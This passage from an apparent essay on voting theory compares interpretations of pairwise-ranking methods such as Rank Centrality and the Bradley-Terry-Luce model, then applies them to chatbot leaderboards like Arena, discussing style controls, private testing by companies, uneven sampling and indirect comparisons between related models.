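At $\beta = 5$, this is about 5.1, so the winner provides at least 19 per cent of the best possible average utility, however many candidates there are. First-place voting does much worse, with a distortion of at least about 49 for 100 candidates and the same noise.

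Without noise, Borda and Copeland can do arbitrarily badly. The guarantees therefore depend on voters being less consistent when they care less. The guarantees also require comparing different people's utilities, which many economists are reluctant to do.

The paper gives no bound for Rank Centrality, but it shows that any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about $\frac{5}{8}\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. That bound would apply to Rank Centrality if election officials rounded the margins before calculating the scores.

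### What depends on the interpretation

On complete ballots, each candidate gets the same score from Rank Centrality as from convergence voting, so the two methods are the same mathematical function there. Any property that follows from the formula, such as never electing a Condorcet loser, therefore holds for both.

A reason for using the function in one setting may not apply in another. The average of twenty measurements of a table estimates its length, while the average of twenty people's preferred room temperatures is a possible compromise. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody concludes that the room has a correct temperature that people are trying to guess. Similarly, the error bounds for Rank Centrality don't show that an election winner is the best candidate, and interpreting convergence voting as a negotiation doesn't show that a chess rating is fair.

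The different aims also explain why, when ballots are incomplete, convergence voting uses counts of voters while Rank Centrality uses fractions to estimate the win probabilities.

The interpretation also determines whether a larger electorate means less error. On the epistemic view it usually does, as long as voters are competent and their mistakes are not too closely related. On the descriptive view, a larger sample describes the population more accurately, but the population may be wrong about the candidates. On the preference-aggregation view, extra voters add their own wishes rather than correct the judgement of the others, and including them makes the result fairer to them.

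The meaning of a confidence interval also depends on what the votes are meant to measure. C beat B by 11–9, or 55 per cent. If the votes are noisy evidence about which candidate is better, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 22 percentage points either way, so the result is weak evidence. If we want to know what the members of a 40-member club prefer, and only 20 of them, chosen at random, voted, the margin falls to about 16 points. If the club has 20 members and all of them voted, there is no sampling error and 55 per cent is exact. For someone who regards the vote as a decision, C has won by two votes, and an interval is no reason to call the result a tie, though it could still help predict whether the same members would vote the same way next month.

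The views differ on whether results against a third candidate, A, should affect how B and C are ranked. If the BTL model describes how voters judge quality, B's large win over A is evidence that B is better than C. On the preference-aggregation view, Arrow's independence condition would forbid using that win. Bana and colleagues reject the condition and also treat A's results as evidence, but of voters' feelings rather than candidates' qualities. On the descriptive reading, a score that averages over the field depends on which candidates are in it, and it doesn't measure whom voters prefer when only B and C are running.

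Weighting the votes of experts makes sense if the aim is to find a correct answer. If voters err independently and voter $v$ is right with probability $p_v$, the most accurate rule for two equally plausible options gives $v$ a weight proportional to

$$\log \frac{p_v}{1 - p_v}.$$

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time should count as much as 5.4 voters who are right 60 per cent of the time. On the preference-aggregation view, knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to more influence. Bana and colleagues do allow unequal weights, but their example is a company whose shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. A pollster may also weight voters to make the sample resemble the population.

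### Chatbot leaderboards

Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by the votes of visitors to its website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or for neither, before seeing the models' names. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

The ranking comes from a BTL model with additions. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, added features for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. In the logarithmic form, the odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ become

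$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = u_i - u_j + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k,$$

where each $x_k$ is a difference between the two answers, such as their difference in length, and $\gamma_k$ is its estimated effect on the vote.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes. Since July 2025, the fit has given more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users who seemed to vote arbitrarily. In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in one type of vote: voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

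Arena calls its ranking the best estimate of the "true underlying ranking", which sounds as if votes are evidence of a correct ranking. But its *FAQ* says that the leaderboards are "grounded in community judgment", and LMArena's introduction for new users says, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"

The choice of method depends on which description is right. If the score is meant to measure what visitors like, and they like long answers with many headings, removing the effect of length and formatting makes it less accurate. The same adjustment removes a bias if the score is meant to measure the substance of the answers. The preference for the answer on the left has nothing to do with either model, so its effect should be removed under every interpretation.

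Some evidence supports reading the scores as measures of quality. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that the 2024 article introducing Chatbot Arena showed that visitors' votes agreed with expert judgements. This is an outside check that elections lack, but it covers only the prompts and models the experts judged.

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). According to an excerpt on software developer Simon Willison's blog, the study began when researchers who had submitted an open model noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial models. They then learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. The study found that some companies published only their best result, and that makers of commercial models also got more data from the site. The researchers concluded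 that companies were fitting their models to Arena rather than improving the models' general quality.

Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if nobody adapts a model to the site. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. By the earlier rule of thumb, each log-score has a standard error of about 0.063, and the luckiest version's score will typically be about 0.10 too high. That score would imply that the version wins 52.4 per cent of votes against an identical model. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately, but it marks a score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after its release. New votes remove the luck, but a model that a company has adapted to Arena's visitors keeps its advantage.

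One example of such adaptation is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in April 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". If the score only describes what visitors prefer, the version deserved its rank, and the problem was that readers took it for the standard model. But the optimisation itself is a reason to doubt the score if it is supposed to measure quality.

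*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes, from Singh and colleagues' findings, that preference leaderboards seem to measure how well answers persuade typical users rather than how well models perform long, consequential tasks. Those findings are weak evidence for the conclusion, because private testing and uneven sampling can distort a ranking whatever voters reward, but the conclusion may still be right. Showing that voters reward persuasion would require cases where they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one.

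Uneven sampling is also a concern in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). It reports that BTL rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena's reweighting prevents popular pairings from dominating the fit, but it can't add the votes a new model lacks, and Arena says the reweighting widens the confidence intervals.

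Strategic votes are a danger here too, since companies benefit from high scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that leaderboards remain open to manipulation as long as they rely on the BTL model, even if their operators act in good faith.

BTL scores are also limited to comparing models with each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on chatbots, 17.0 per cent of which were for "both are bad". That share had risen, and after accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, the study attributes the rest of the rise to the people voting. If voters become harder to please, they may reject answers they would once have accepted, while the BTL scores stay the same. *3D GameDev Arena* counts a vote of "both bad" as half a win for each side, so its scores can't show whether people liked either game.

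Arena also relies on models' results against third models to compare them. It keeps using votes on models it has removed from the leaderboard because those votes help estimate the strength of the remaining models. Bakshi and colleagues tested these indirect comparisons with 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. On average, the two agreed closely for models from different companies, with direct log-odds 0.99 times as large as the indirect ones.

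The discrepancy was larger between two versions of the same model, where the direct log-odds were about 1.28 times those implied by results against other models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of decisive votes, rather than the implied 60.3 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues explain this with Debreu's 1960 example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently.

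Correcting for family relationships barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, because the ordinary scores make the two versions look closer than they are. But that company can ask people to compare the two directly.
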